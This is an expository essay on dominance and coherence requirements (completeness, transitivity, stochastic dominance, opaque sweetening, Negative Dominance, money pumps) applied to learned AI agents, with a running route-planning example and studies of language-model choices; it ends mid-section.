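# Dominance and coherence requirements on the choices of learned AI agents

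## Preferences, choices and learned agents

Decision theory studies how agents choose and how they ought to choose, and much of it consists of requirements on choice. A dominance requirement forbids choosing an option when an available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. A coherence requirement concerns how an agent's preferences fit together. It might require, for instance, that they never run in a circle or that they rank every pair of options. Economists and philosophers developed these requirements mainly with people in mind. AI researchers now apply them to learned agents, systems that acquire their way of choosing through training instead of following rules their designers wrote. Because nobody writes down a learned agent's preferences, it is an open question which of these requirements designers can impose on it, and how.

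### Preference, indifference and the preferential gap

Accounts of preference usually start from a single relation, "at least as preferred as" (≽). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) defines strict preference and indifference in terms of it. An agent strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A is at least as preferred as B and B is not at least as preferred as A. It is indifferent between them (A ~ B) when each is at least as preferred as the other. It has a preferential gap between them (A ∥ B) when neither is at least as preferred as the other, a case that everyday talk tends to overlook.

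Suppose a software agent plans deliveries for a firm that cares about time and cost. It can send a parcel by any of three routes. Saving an hour is worth between $15 and $25 to the firm, with no exact figure. The total cost of each route is its bill plus the value of the hours it takes, so the total depends on the hourly rate used.

| Route | Hours | Bill | Total at $15 an hour | Total at $20 an hour | Total at $25 an hour |
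|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $100 | $250 | $300 | $350 |
| A− | 10 | $110 | $260 | $310 | $360 |
| B | 6 | $180 | $270 | $300 | $330 |

Route A is better than A− at every rate, because it takes the same time and costs $10 less, so A ≻ A−. Route B costs $80 more than A and saves four hours, so it is better than A only if an hour is worth more than $20. The range includes rates above and below $20, and the agent has no reason to pick one rate over another, so A ∥ B. Route B costs $70 more than A−, which lowers the break-even rate to $17.50. That rate is also inside the range, so A− ∥ B.

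The small-improvement test shows that A and B are not tied over the whole range of rates. If two options tie, any improvement to one of them, however small, makes it the preferred one, and any worsening makes the other preferred. At exactly $20 an hour A and B do tie, at $300 each, and adding $10 to A's bill makes B better. Over the whole range, the extra $10 does not make either route better at every rate. The same is true of any bill between $80 and $120 for the ten-hour route. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, used the test to argue that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are not the only ways two things can compare, and that some pairs are "on a par".

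The test assumes transitivity. Someone who insists that the agent must rank every pair could accept A ~ B and B ~ A− alongside A ≻ A−, and conclude that indifference is not transitive. *The small improvement argument* (2008) raises a different doubt: the same pattern might arise because "better than" is vague, so that it is indeterminate, rather than false, that A is better than B. The delivery example settles both doubts by stipulating a range of rates, but both remain for a system that comes with no such statement.

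Gaps also differ in how an agent could close them. The firm may have an exact price for an hour but have failed to pass it on. It may have no price yet, and might settle on $18 or $23 if it thought about it. Or it may have no way to weigh time against money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these three kinds of incompleteness uniquely resolvable, multiply resolvable and irresolvable. Asking the firm would close the first kind of gap but might not close the third. Much of the literature calls options with a gap between them "incommensurable", but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some authors use the word for things that one can rank but not measure on a common scale.

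### The axioms

Most of the debate about coherence turns on five conditions, the axioms of the standard theory and one weaker relative:

- Completeness: for every pair of options, the agent strictly prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as preferred as B, and B as C, then A is at least as preferred as C.
- Acyclicity: strict preferences never run in a circle, as they would in A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.
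- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that yields X with some probability and Z otherwise to the same gamble with Y in the place of X.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when X is likely enough and worse than Y when Z is likely enough.

Acyclicity is weaker than transitivity, which implies it. The other four conditions together characterise an expected-utility maximiser, an agent whose choices maximise the probability-weighted average of a single numerical utility. The delivery agent's preferences over its three routes violate completeness but satisfy transitivity and acyclicity, because its only strict preference, A ≻ A−, has no other preference to conflict with.

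### What training shapes

Reinforcement learning is a common way to train an agent. The agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to receive more. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the standard set-up, in which a reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the agent's policy is the rule that maps situations to actions. Training searches for a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. A value function estimates the expected return from a given situation onwards. For the delivery agent, the reward might be −1 for each dollar of the bill and −20 for each hour, which would give A and B −300 each.

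Often nobody can write down the reward function, so developers train a second network, a reward model, to predict which of two outputs people prefer, and use its score as the reward. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry formula, as Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) note in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. In this formula, each item i has a hidden score θᵢ, and people choose i over j with probability e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ). Equal scores give even odds, and a large difference makes people almost certain to choose the higher-scoring item.

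The reward function is used to train the agent and is not itself a preference of the agent's. The trained policy may or may not make choices that match the reward function's ranking. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes researchers for using "reward" inconsistently, to mean the intrinsic desirability of a state, a signal that promotes learning, the usefulness of a state as a means, or a goal.

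A learned agent can satisfy a requirement such as dominance in three ways. First, its decision rule may guarantee it. Software that computes each route's total at a fixed rate and takes the lowest cannot pick A− when A is available, whatever rate it learned. Second, the training objective may reward it. Designers penalise every choice of A− over A, and the agent learns to avoid such choices, at least in situations like those it met in training. Third, the agent may satisfy the requirement in tests although nobody built or trained it to do so. This is the weakest basis for relying on the requirement, because a designer can infer little from the tests about cases unlike those tested.

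Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, give an example of each. They had twelve language models choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation, by answering with a single letter. A language model gives every possible next word or letter a numerical score, its logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Because logits are numbers, the model's ranking within one menu is transitive by construction. Transitivity is not guaranteed across three separate questions about three pairs, where the proportion of consistent triples ranged from 0.857 to 1.000 depending on the model. Buchanan and Foster also trained one model, Llama 3.1 8B, towards two attitudes to risk, one close to neutral and one more averse, and its choices were close to both targets. In tests of dominance, all twelve models scored 1.000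 on pairs in which one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk. However, a pair counts as passed if the better portfolio is the more probable answer, so a model could in principle earn a perfect score while picking the worse one 49% of the time.

### Inferring preferences from choices

A trained network consists of numerical weights, none of which is an explicit record that the agent prefers A to B, so an observer has to infer preferences from the agent's choices. Researchers disagree about whether to call what they infer a preference. Chawla and colleagues use the word to mean only that a model behaves as if some ordering produced its choices. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, thinks it is a mistake to treat language models as decision-makers at all, since a model that recommends Lisbon over Barcelona is predicting text and has no stake in the holiday.

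Buchanan and Foster are more hopeful, because anyone can read the logits of a model with public weights. But a logit measures a disposition to produce a label. When they offered the same portfolio as both option A and option B, most models strongly favored one letter. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.000 on a scale where 1 means even treatment, and the best model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.836. If logits were read directly as preferences, Gemma's score would mean that it strictly preferred a portfolio to itself. Buchanan and Foster removed this effect from most of their other measures by swapping the labels and averaging the results.

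Their measure of completeness needs similar care. It is the probability that a model answers with one of the letters on the menu, so it measures how reliably the model follows the format of the question. Ten of the twelve models scored above 0.96. The delivery agent, instructed to answer "A" or "B", would score 1 despite having a preferential gap.

Analysts can record how often an agent picks each option when it faces the same choice many times, but they need an assumption to infer preferences from those frequencies. A weak one, in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), is that the agent picks its preferred option more than half the time. If the delivery agent picks A over B in 50 trials out of 100, it may be indifferent, it may have a gap and pick arbitrarily, or it may have a slight preference hidden by random variation. Wang makes the same point about policy entropy, which measures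 how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities and is high in all three cases. A lopsided record doesn't establish a preference either, since an agent with a gap might always take whichever route comes first on the list.

Economists encountered this problem long ago. Complete indifference is compatible with any behaviour, as *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) observes. Davidson and Marschak warned in 1959 that reading every inconsistency as a tie "would probably make indifference all-pervasive", as quoted in *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024).

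Adding A− partly helps to distinguish a tie from a gap. An agent for which A and B tie at $20 an hour, and whose choices contain little noise, will split evenly between A and B and almost never choose A− over B. An agent that has a gap and chooses at random will split evenly between A and B and between A− and B, but always choose A over A−. No single score with random noise added can produce this second pattern. If the noise is small enough for A to beat A− every time, and B has the same score as A, then B must also beat A− every time.

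Chawla and colleagues tested whether models' choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This requires that if a model picks i over j at least half the time, and j over k at least half the time, it picks i over k at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. The researchers asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair in sets of 50 items, using four wordings and showing each pair in both orders. The models judged which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were too large for a single noisy ranking to explain, and significant violations remained when the researchers held wording and order fixed.

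Ruling out a single noisy ordering does not establish a gap. Chawla and colleagues explain the records as a mixture of several internally consistent orderings, with one ordering determining each answer. On the moral dilemmas, their estimates of the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Suppose a delivery agent values an hour at $15 in half of its decisions and at $25 in the other half. Its preferences are complete at every moment, yet it splits evenly between A and B and between A− and B, and always chooses A over A−. The agent that has a gap and flips a coin produces exactly the same record. Noise that grows when two options are hard to compare could also produce it. An observer needs evidence other than choice frequencies to tell these agents apart.

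One possibility is to allow richer answers than a single choice. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people choose as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of gift cards. The choices of 100 of them came close to maximising a utility, and 83% of those 100 had at least one tie between different items, which allowing only one choice per menu could have hidden. However, the experiment's incentives presuppose a utility maximiser, so it can detect ties but not incomparable options. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, mention a proposal to count two options as incomparable when a person will pay a small price to postpone the decision, since an indifferent person has no reason to pay.

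Giving a learned agent any such option to abstain introduces distortions of its own. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked them to compare bundles whose order the ranking did not settle. All four nearly always compared bundles by their best item, even when this meant ranking one item above twenty, and they seldom flagged this as an assumption. When "there is not enough information to decide" was added to the possible answers in a related task, Gemini 2.5 Pro became better at spotting open cases, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet began to choose that answer even where the ranking settled the question. The models were reasoning about another party's preferences, and newer releases have since overtaken all four. Still, changing the form of the answer changed how many gaps in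 the preferences an observer would have counted.

### Rational requirement and prediction

People often conflate a normative and a predictive claim about each axiom. For completeness, the normative claim is that a rational agent must have complete preferences, and the predictive claim is that sufficiently capable AI systems will have them. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* opens with a sentence that lists how to make good decisions and what sufficiently advanced AI might be like as two topics on which somebody will bring up expected utility. The two claims need different support. For the normative claim, a philosopher has to show that an agent without the property goes wrong by its own standards, for example because it is open to a money pump, a series of offers that leads it through its own preferences to a result it could have foreseen and avoided. The predictive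 claim depends on what training rewards, whether anybody makes such offers, and what an agent must give up to be immune to them.

Either claim can be true while the other is false. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2013) describes the standard view, on which agents with incomplete preferences are irrational, although such preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life. If that view is right, many competent people are less than fully rational, and a competent machine might be too. The paper aims to revise the theory so that it can advise such agents. Even if rationality permits incomplete preferences, as the paper suggests, training may remove them. A delivery agent that learns from a reward of minus $20 an hour could come to treat A and B as tied and B as better than A−, although the firm's own values did not rank either pair.

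An accurate description of an agent's preferences is also not a reason to keep them. Cailloux and Destercke give the case of a recruiter who models past hiring decisions and finds a bias against some social group. The model that best fits those decisions reproduces the bias, but the recruiter wants one that departs from it. Designers of learned agents may likewise want an agent to satisfy an axiom that it doesn't satisfy after training, or to violate one that it does. For example, a firm with no exact price for an hour could reasonably prefer software that reports the gap between A and B to software that decides between them using a price nobody at the firm set.

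## Dominance between options and between gambles

Several requirements are called "dominance". Some compare options whose results are certain, and others compare gambles, either state by state or by the probabilities of their outcomes alone. An agent that ranks every pair of outcomes can satisfy all of these requirements together, but some of them conflict for an agent with preferential gaps, and philosophers disagree about which to give up. Each requirement applies to a single choice, so an agent can make a series of individually permissible choices and still end up with a dominated result.

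### Pareto, statewise and stochastic dominance

Pareto dominance applies to sure options. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) states it for options with two scores. If x ≥ x′ and y ≥ y′, then (x, y) is at least as preferred as (x′, y′). The strict version adds that the agent prefers (x, y) if, in addition, either score is higher. The strict version therefore requires the delivery agent to prefer route A to A−, but it does not rank A against B.

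Most choices involve uncertainty. A gamble assigns an outcome to each state of the world, where a state is one way things might turn out, such as a coin landing heads. Statewise dominance requires an agent to prefer gamble G to gamble G′ if G's outcome is at least as preferred in every state and strictly preferred in at least one. Bales and colleagues, who take the principle from Robert Nozick, give an example of its misuse. Someone who hears an air-raid siren reasons that they will either die in the raid or survive it, and that either way they would rather not have spent the time in an uncomfortable shelter. This reasoning fails because sheltering makes death less likely. The principle is reliable only when the probabilities of the states don't depend on the choice, as in all the cases below.

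Stochastic dominance ignores which outcome goes with which state. It requires an agent to prefer G to G′ if two conditions hold:

- for every possible outcome X of either gamble, G is at least as likely as G′ to yield something at least as preferred as X;
- for some possible outcome Y, G is more likely than G′ to yield something at least as preferred as Y.

In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) illustrate the difference with a fair coin and two gambles called "sugar" and "no sugar".

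| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar | $4 | $2 |
| No sugar | $1 | $3 |

Sugar pays more on heads and less on tails, so neither gamble statewise dominates the other. Stochastic dominance depends on how likely each gamble is to pay at least a given amount.

| Chance of getting at least | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| No sugar | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Sugar's chance is never lower and is higher in two cases, so anyone who prefers more money to less must choose sugar. The rationale is that a half chance of $3 is worth the same whether it comes on heads or on tails. If the two payoffs of "no sugar" were swapped, sugar would pay more on both sides of the coin. A gamble that statewise dominates another also stochastically dominates it, provided a state in which it does better has some chance of occurring. The coin flip shows that a gamble can stochastically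 dominate another without statewise dominating it.

Preferential gaps cause a problem for the usual definition of dominance between gambles, as an example from Russell that Lederman discusses shows. Suppose an agent prefers one bundle of fruit to another only if it contains more of one kind and no less of the other. Gamble F gives a 70% chance of two apples and two oranges, and a 30% chance of nothing. Gamble G gives a one-in-three chance each of two apples, of two oranges, and of two of both. F is more likely than G to yield at least two apples (70% against 67%), at least two oranges (the same figures) and at least two of both (70% against 33%). By the usual definition F dominates G, although F may yield nothing and G always yields some fruit. Lederman's corrected definition divides each gamble's probability into pieces and pairs each piece of F with an equal-sized piece of G. F dominates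 G only if, under some pairing, F's outcome is at least as preferred in every pair and strictly preferred in at least one. No pairing meets this condition here, because F has a 30% chance of yielding no fruit and no outcome of G is as bad as that.

### Opaque sweetening

*Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) describes an agent that has no preference between two items, A and B, even when a dollar is added to one of them. If A+ and B+ are the items with a dollar added, the agent prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but has no preference between A+ and B, or between B+ and A.

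Someone tosses a coin to decide which of two opaque boxes gets item A and which gets item B. A second toss decides which box gets a dollar. The agent sees the dollar go into the right-hand box but does not know which box holds which item. It may take one box.

| | A is in the right box | B is in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right box | A+ | B+ |
| Take the left box | B | A |

Statewise dominance doesn't settle whether the agent must take the right box, because both columns contain a gap. Stochastic dominance does require the right box, because it offers even chances of A+ and B+, while the left box offers even chances of A and B. This requirement still holds under Lederman's correction, since A+ can be matched with A and B+ with B.

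The delivery agent can face the same problem. Let B− be route B with $10 added to its bill, so that it costs $190. Route A is $90 cheaper than B− and four hours slower, so the two break even if an hour is worth $22.50, which is inside the firm's range of $15 to $25. The agent therefore has a gap between A and B−, as it does between B and A−. Suppose one depot will use route A on heads and B on tails, while another will use B− on heads and A− on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the depots. Yet the first depot's average total is $260, $300 or $340 if an hour is worth $15, $20 or $25, and the second depot's is $10 higher in each case.

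Bales and colleagues set out Hare's arguments on both sides. One argument for taking the right box is that the agent knows of a reason to take it, the dollar, and of no reason to take the left. Another uses a simpler game with a single opaque box that holds A or B, depending on a coin toss. The agent can take the box with or without a dollar, and obviously it should take the dollar. The chances of each outcome are the same as in the two-box game. If only the outcomes and their probabilities matter to what an agent may choose, it must therefore take the right box in the two-box game.

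Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* also credits Hare with a third argument, which swaps the right box's payoffs between heads and tails. The left box pays A on heads and B on tails, while the right box pays B+ on heads and A+ on tails. The right box's swapped twin pays A+ on heads and B+ on tails, so it is better than the left box however the coin lands. An agent should be indifferent between a gamble and its twin, so it should also prefer the right box to the left one.

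Hare leans towards prospectism, which delivers this verdict. It permits an action if and only if the action has the highest expected utility on at least one way of filling the gaps in the agent's preferences that respects its existing ones. Every such way gives A+ more utility than A and B+ more than B, so the right box always has the higher expected utility. The verdict also follows without expected utility if, as Bader argues in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), agents should compare gambles by stochastic dominance even when some of the outcomes are not comparable.

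### The case for taking either box

The opposing argument is that the agent already knows it would have no preference if it could look inside the boxes. If A were on the right, it would be choosing between A+ and B, and if B were on the right, between B+ and A. Hare finds it plausible that an agent may defer to a better-informed version of itself, in which case it may take the left box.

Bales and colleagues turn this thought into a principle they call Competitiveness. An action is competitive if in every state its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative, and every competitive action is permissible. Francis and Gustafsson discuss Statewise Maximality, a close equivalent stated for preferences: if, in every state, an agent may lack a preference for G's outcome, it may lack a preference for G. Both boxes are competitive, so the agent may take either. With the single box, the agent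 compares A+ with A or B+ with B, so on this view ordinary dominance requires it to take the dollar.

Schoenfield's argument relies less on intuition and more on theory. In *Decision Making in the Face of Parity* (2014), she imagines a donor who must deliver cash either to a programme that would serve 50 extra meals a day to homeless people or to a school arts programme. Neither use of the money is better than the other, and a small improvement to one would not make it better. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. A traveller with a heavy suitcase is walking east and would welcome a lift. Schoenfield thinks the donor need not drive east, because the donor is certain that doing so will not lead to a better outcome than driving west. In her view, expected value matters only as a guide to actual value, and a theory that requires the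 donor to drive east has an "expected-value fetish".

Both papers also dispute the argument that the dollar is a reason to choose one option and nothing counts against it. Schoenfield replies that this depends on how one counts reasons. "I would help one of the two programmes" is a reason to drive in either direction, but "I would help whichever programme is in the west" is a reason only to drive west. In a counterexample from Bales and colleagues, a charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop (A) and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop (B). It adds a dollar to the right-hand box, and if the coin landed heads, it also adds a suit to each box.

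| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | A, a suit and $1 | B and $1 |
| Left box | B and a suit | A |

The recipient strongly prefers casual clothes (voucher B) plus a suit to anything that includes voucher A, and otherwise has no preference between outcomes with A and outcomes with B. Both boxes offer a half chance of A, of B and of a suit, and only the right box has the dollar. Counting considerations one by one therefore favours the right box, but the left box is the sensible choice, since only it can deliver the combination the recipient wants most. The example is a good objection to adding up parts of outcomes, but not to stochastic dominance, which compares whole outcomes. Stochastic dominance does not favour the right box here, because the left box has a half chance of B with a suit and the right box has no chance of anything as good.

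Bales and colleagues also object to how prospectism handles changes in the odds. Suppose a die decides the contents, and A goes in the right box only on a six. In the game with a single box, the agent should still take the dollar, whatever the odds. With two boxes, prospectism now permits either, because the right box offers a one-in-six chance of A+ and the left a five-in-six chance of A. They find it odd that a requirement so simply motivated should disappear when the odds shift. Someone who accepts stochastic dominance can answer that the shift matters because the left box now gives a much better chance of A, which is worth more than a dollar on some ways of filling in the preference gap between A and B.

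### Deference and final outcomes

Francis and Gustafsson defend stochastic dominance by looking for the principle behind the appeal to full information. An agent can't defer to its informed self about everything. For example, one gamble might pay A+ on heads and A on tails, and another A on heads and A+ on tails. Once the agent has seen the coin, it will certainly prefer one of them, but before the toss it should be indifferent. Its informed self's lack of indifference therefore doesn't permit it to lack indifference now.

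A defender of deference could restrict it to attitudes that bear directly on which option to choose. Francis and Gustafsson reply with a choice between betting on heads, betting on tails and not betting. The agent knows that its informed self will think one of the bets is better than not betting, but betting may still be irrational. The defender therefore needs a restriction that includes "does not prefer" but excludes attitudes such as "one of the bets is better than not betting", and Francis and Gustafsson see no good reason for such a restriction.

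Schoenfield's argument relies on the idea that decision theory should serve an agent's preferences over final outcomes, not on deference. One could try to make this idea precise by comparing gambles state by state, adding up how much better or worse the outcomes are and counting a state as neutral if it contains a gap. That supports what Francis and Gustafsson call Strict Statewise Maximality, a stronger rule than Statewise Maximality. It requires an agent to prefer G to G′ if no state has a worse outcome under G and at least one has a better outcome. They apply the rule to three gambles over three equally likely states. The agent prefers A+ to A and has a gap between B and each of them.

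| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A+ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A+ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A+ |

The agent prefers G₁'s outcome to G₂'s in state 1, G₂'s to G₃'s in state 2, and G₃'s to G₁'s in state 3. In each comparison, it has no preference between the outcomes in the other two states. The rule therefore yields the cycle G₁ ≻ G₂ ≻ G₃ ≻ G₁, even though all three gambles give A+, A and B a one-in-three chance each.

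Bales and colleagues find a similar rule, Strong Competitiveness, plausible. It requires an agent to choose a competitive action when other actions are not competitive, and it would produce the same circle in choices between two gambles at a time. But their case against prospectism uses only the weaker principle, which survives because it permits an agent to lack preferences among the three gambles. The circle does weaken the idea that states with a gap have no bearing on the choice.

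Francis and Gustafsson propose that a gamble should gain support only from considerations that favour its outcomes. Suppose you could become a lawyer, which pays better, or a poet, which is more fulfilling, and you have no preference between the two careers. One gamble makes you a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. The other makes you a poet on heads and a lawyer on tails, and adds a dollar to your salary either way. Fulfilment favours the second gamble on heads and the first on tails by the same amount, so it favours neither overall. Money favours the first gamble on heads and the second on tails, and favours the second overall by a dollar. So nothing you care about favours the first gamble overall. Schoenfield can still reply that the second gamble is certain not to give you a career you prefer to the one the first would have given you. The two sides disagree about whether the considerations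 favouring each career should still count towards the choice of gamble when you have no preference between the careers themselves.

### An argument from transitivity and the sure-thing principle

Francis and Gustafsson also give an argument that does not depend on settling that dispute. Besides transitivity, it uses the sure-thing principle, a relative of the independence axiom, which says that if two gambles have the same outcome in some states, the agent should compare them by looking only at the other states. An agent is "coin-flip indifferent" between X and Y if it is indifferent between a gamble that gives X on heads and Y on tails and one that gives Y on heads and X on tails. They first prove that this relation is transitive. The proof assumes that the relation holds between X and Y and between Y and Z, and uses four gambles over three equally likely states.

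| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | X | Z | Y |
| G₂ | Y | Z | X |
| G₃ | Z | Y | X |
| G₄ | Z | X | Y |

G₁ and G₂ agree in state 2 and swap X and Y in the other two states, so the agent is indifferent between them. For the same reason, it is indifferent between G₂ and G₃, which agree in state 3 and otherwise swap Y and Z, and between G₃ and G₄, which agree in state 1 and otherwise swap X and Y. By transitivity, it is indifferent between G₁ and G₄. These two gambles agree in state 3 and otherwise swap X and Z, so by the sure-thing principle the agent is coin-flip indifferent between X and Z.

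Suppose the possible outcomes are eating an apple, eating an orange and eating poison. The agent has a preferential gap between the apple and the orange, but the poison is worse than both in every respect. Francis and Gustafsson assume that an agent is coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes when one is at least as good as the other in every respect it cares about. For example, the agent does not care whether heads brings the apple and tails the poison or the other way round. The same goes for the orange and the poison. Since coin-flip indifference is transitive, the agent must also be coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange.

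"A on heads, B on tails" is as good as "B on heads, A on tails". "B+ on heads, A+ on tails" is better than the second gamble whichever way the coin lands. By transitivity it is also better than the first, so the agent must prefer the sweetened gamble.

A critic may object that the assumption about poison already contains most of stochastic dominance. Francis and Gustafsson answer that opaque sweetening raised doubts only about cases with gaps, and that their assumption applies only to cases without any. The assumption also doesn't imply a hidden common scale on which the agent could measure how far the apple and the orange each exceed the poison. Anyone who still wants to permit choosing the left box has to reject transitivity, the sure-thing principle or indifference about which side of a coin brings the poison. The sure-thing principle is the most controversial of these because some people's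 ordinary attitudes to risk violate it, but Francis and Gustafsson regard those attitudes as irrational on other grounds. They also note that if rationality forbids gaps, opaque sweetening poses no challenge to stochastic dominance.

### Negative Dominance

Lederman introduced a weaker principle, Negative Dominance, that avoids this dispute. It requires that if an agent prefers gamble G to gamble G′, the agent prefers at least one possible outcome of G to at least one possible outcome of G′. The two outcomes need not belong to the same state, so an agent can prefer the right box without violating the principle, since A+ is better than A. For agents with complete preferences, the principle is uncontroversial because it amounts to the rule that if every outcome of G′ is at least as good as every outcome of G, then G′ is at least as good as G.

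Lederman shows that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence for agents with preferential gaps. Mira collects marbles and matchsticks. She always wants more of either, values each extra one the same, and neither seeks nor avoids risk. She has no preference between keeping what she owns and a trade that gains her four of one and loses her two of the other. In the "Hard Game", she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles if a fair coin lands heads, and gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks if it lands tails. On average she gains one of each, which she would accept as a sure thing. Given her attitude to risk, independence requires her to prefer the game to what she has. But she prefers neither outcome to what she has, so Negative Dominance forbids that preference.

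Lederman would reject the argument for playing if it rested only on the average. Averaging ignores that Mira gets many marbles only when she loses matchsticks. A different game, in which she gains four of each on heads and loses two of each on tails, has the same average and is much easier to accept. It would also be strange for Mira to have no preference when choosing among the two trades and her current collection, but a clear preference once a coin picks the trade.

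Independence leads to the same result with the weaker assumption that Mira values a game at its average when only one kind of item varies. The proof uses a fair four-sided die.

| Roll | Original game | Improved game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 matchsticks | +4 matchsticks |
| 2 | −4 matchsticks | −4 matchsticks, +4 marbles |
| 3 | +4 marbles | +4 marbles |
| 4 | −4 marbles | +4 matchsticks, −4 marbles |

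A coin flip to win or lose four matchsticks averages zero, so Mira is indifferent between it and what she has. The same goes for marbles. The original game is an even mixture of these two flips, so by independence she is also indifferent between the game and what she has.

The improved game adds four marbles to roll 2 and four matchsticks to roll 4 and takes nothing away, so Mira prefers it to what she has. We can also group its rolls differently. Rolls 2 and 3 both bring four marbles, with an average loss of two matchsticks. Rolls 1 and 4 both bring four matchsticks, with an average loss of two marbles. Independence lets her replace each pair with its average, which turns the improved game into the Hard Game. She must therefore prefer the Hard Game to what she has, contrary to Negative Dominance.

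The result doesn't depend on Mira's exact attitudes. Lederman proves versions that allow for risk aversion and for diminishing interest in further marbles, and others in which the agent accepts some trades between the two goods. But gaps must remain in both directions, for trades that give up marbles and for trades that give up matchsticks.

Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance with a more familiar example. A new employee can take $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation, or a coin flip between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin flip averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values both money and vacation linearly should prefer the guaranteed offer, which exceeds both averages, even if they do not prefer it to either package in the coin flip.

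Putting a price on a vacation day shows how this can happen.

| Value of a day | Plain offer | $100,000 and 55 days | $200,000 and 5 days | Average of the coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $195,000 | $155,000 | $205,000 | $180,000 |
| $2,000 | $230,000 | $210,000 | $210,000 | $210,000 |
| $4,000 | $300,000 | $320,000 | $220,000 | $270,000 |

If the employee's prices range from $1,000 to $4,000, the plain offer has a gap with each package. It still beats the coin flip at every price. It also beats at least one of the packages at every price, but which one depends on the price. Negative Dominance requires the plain offer to beat the same package at every price, which it does not.

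Lederman considers a related explanation for Mira's case. Perhaps one of the trades is better for her than what she has, but it is indeterminate which one. The Hard Game could then be determinately better even though neither prize is determinately better. But this explanation does not help the many people who accept gaps and think that in such cases there is no fact, even an indeterminate one, about which option is better.

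One can also keep Negative Dominance and give up independence. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance is consistent with stochastic dominance together with valuing a gamble at its average whenever the agent can rank all its outcomes against one another. In the theory used for the proof, Mira is indifferent between what she has and a flip for matchsticks, and between what she has and a flip for marbles, but not between what she has and an even mixture of the two flips. Lederman finds giving up either principle less than fully satisfying. The case for giving up Negative Dominance seems stronger when the gaps in the agent's preferences come from a known range of exchange rates, as with the employee or the delivery firm, because the table of prices then explains the preference for the gamble.

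### What an agent has to compute

Pareto dominance requires a separate score for each thing the agent cares about, but no probabilities and no exchange rate between the scores. If a designer combines the scores into a weighted sum, the weights determine whether the dominant option still gets the higher total.

Statewise dominance and Competitiveness require the agent to compare the outcomes of its options in each state. Suppose the delivery agent has separate forecasts of delays on routes A and B. It can't tell from these whether the same snowstorm would delay both routes, so it can't make a statewise comparison. Stochastic dominance requires only the separate forecasts and a way of ranking outcomes. Negative Dominance requires even less, since the agent needs only a list of each option's possible outcomes and a comparison of each pair, without their probabilities.

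An agent that calculates expected totals at a fixed $20 an hour has no gaps, so it satisfies all of these requirements without making any of the comparisons. For an agent with gaps, the information it receives can determine which principles it can follow. The games with one and two opaque boxes offer identical chances of identical outcomes, but Bales and colleagues think a rational agent may treat them differently and take the dollar only in the one-box game. An agent that receives only the outcomes and probabilities for each option cannot tell the games apart, so any rule that makes it take the dollar from the single box will also make it take the right box.

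## Transitivity and circular preferences

Circular preferences are the usual example of how individually permissible choices can together produce a dominated result. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay $1 for the swap. It owns A, and a trader makes three offers.

| Offer | Agent owns after accepting | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| C in exchange for A and $1 | C | $1 |
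| B in exchange for C and $1 | B | $2 |
| A in exchange for B and $1 | A | $3 |

The agent owns A again but has $3 less, and the trader can repeat the offers. If the agent had refused all three, it would still have A and the $3.

This argument, the classic money pump, assumes that the agent wants money as well as A, B and C, and that its preferences stay the same however much it has already paid. It also assumes that someone offers the trades, and that the agent decides on each one by comparing only what it owns with what it would own after the trade. The last assumption is the easiest to challenge, because an agent that knows which offers are coming can take them into account.

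### Looking ahead and keeping to a plan

Suppose the agent knows all three offers in advance, and the trader leaves as soon as the agent refuses one. The agent can reason backwards from the last offer. If it owned B, it would pay for A and end up with A and $3 less. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A instead of C, and it prefers C, so it would refuse that offer. Knowing this, the agent pays $1 for C, which it wanted, and makes no further trades.

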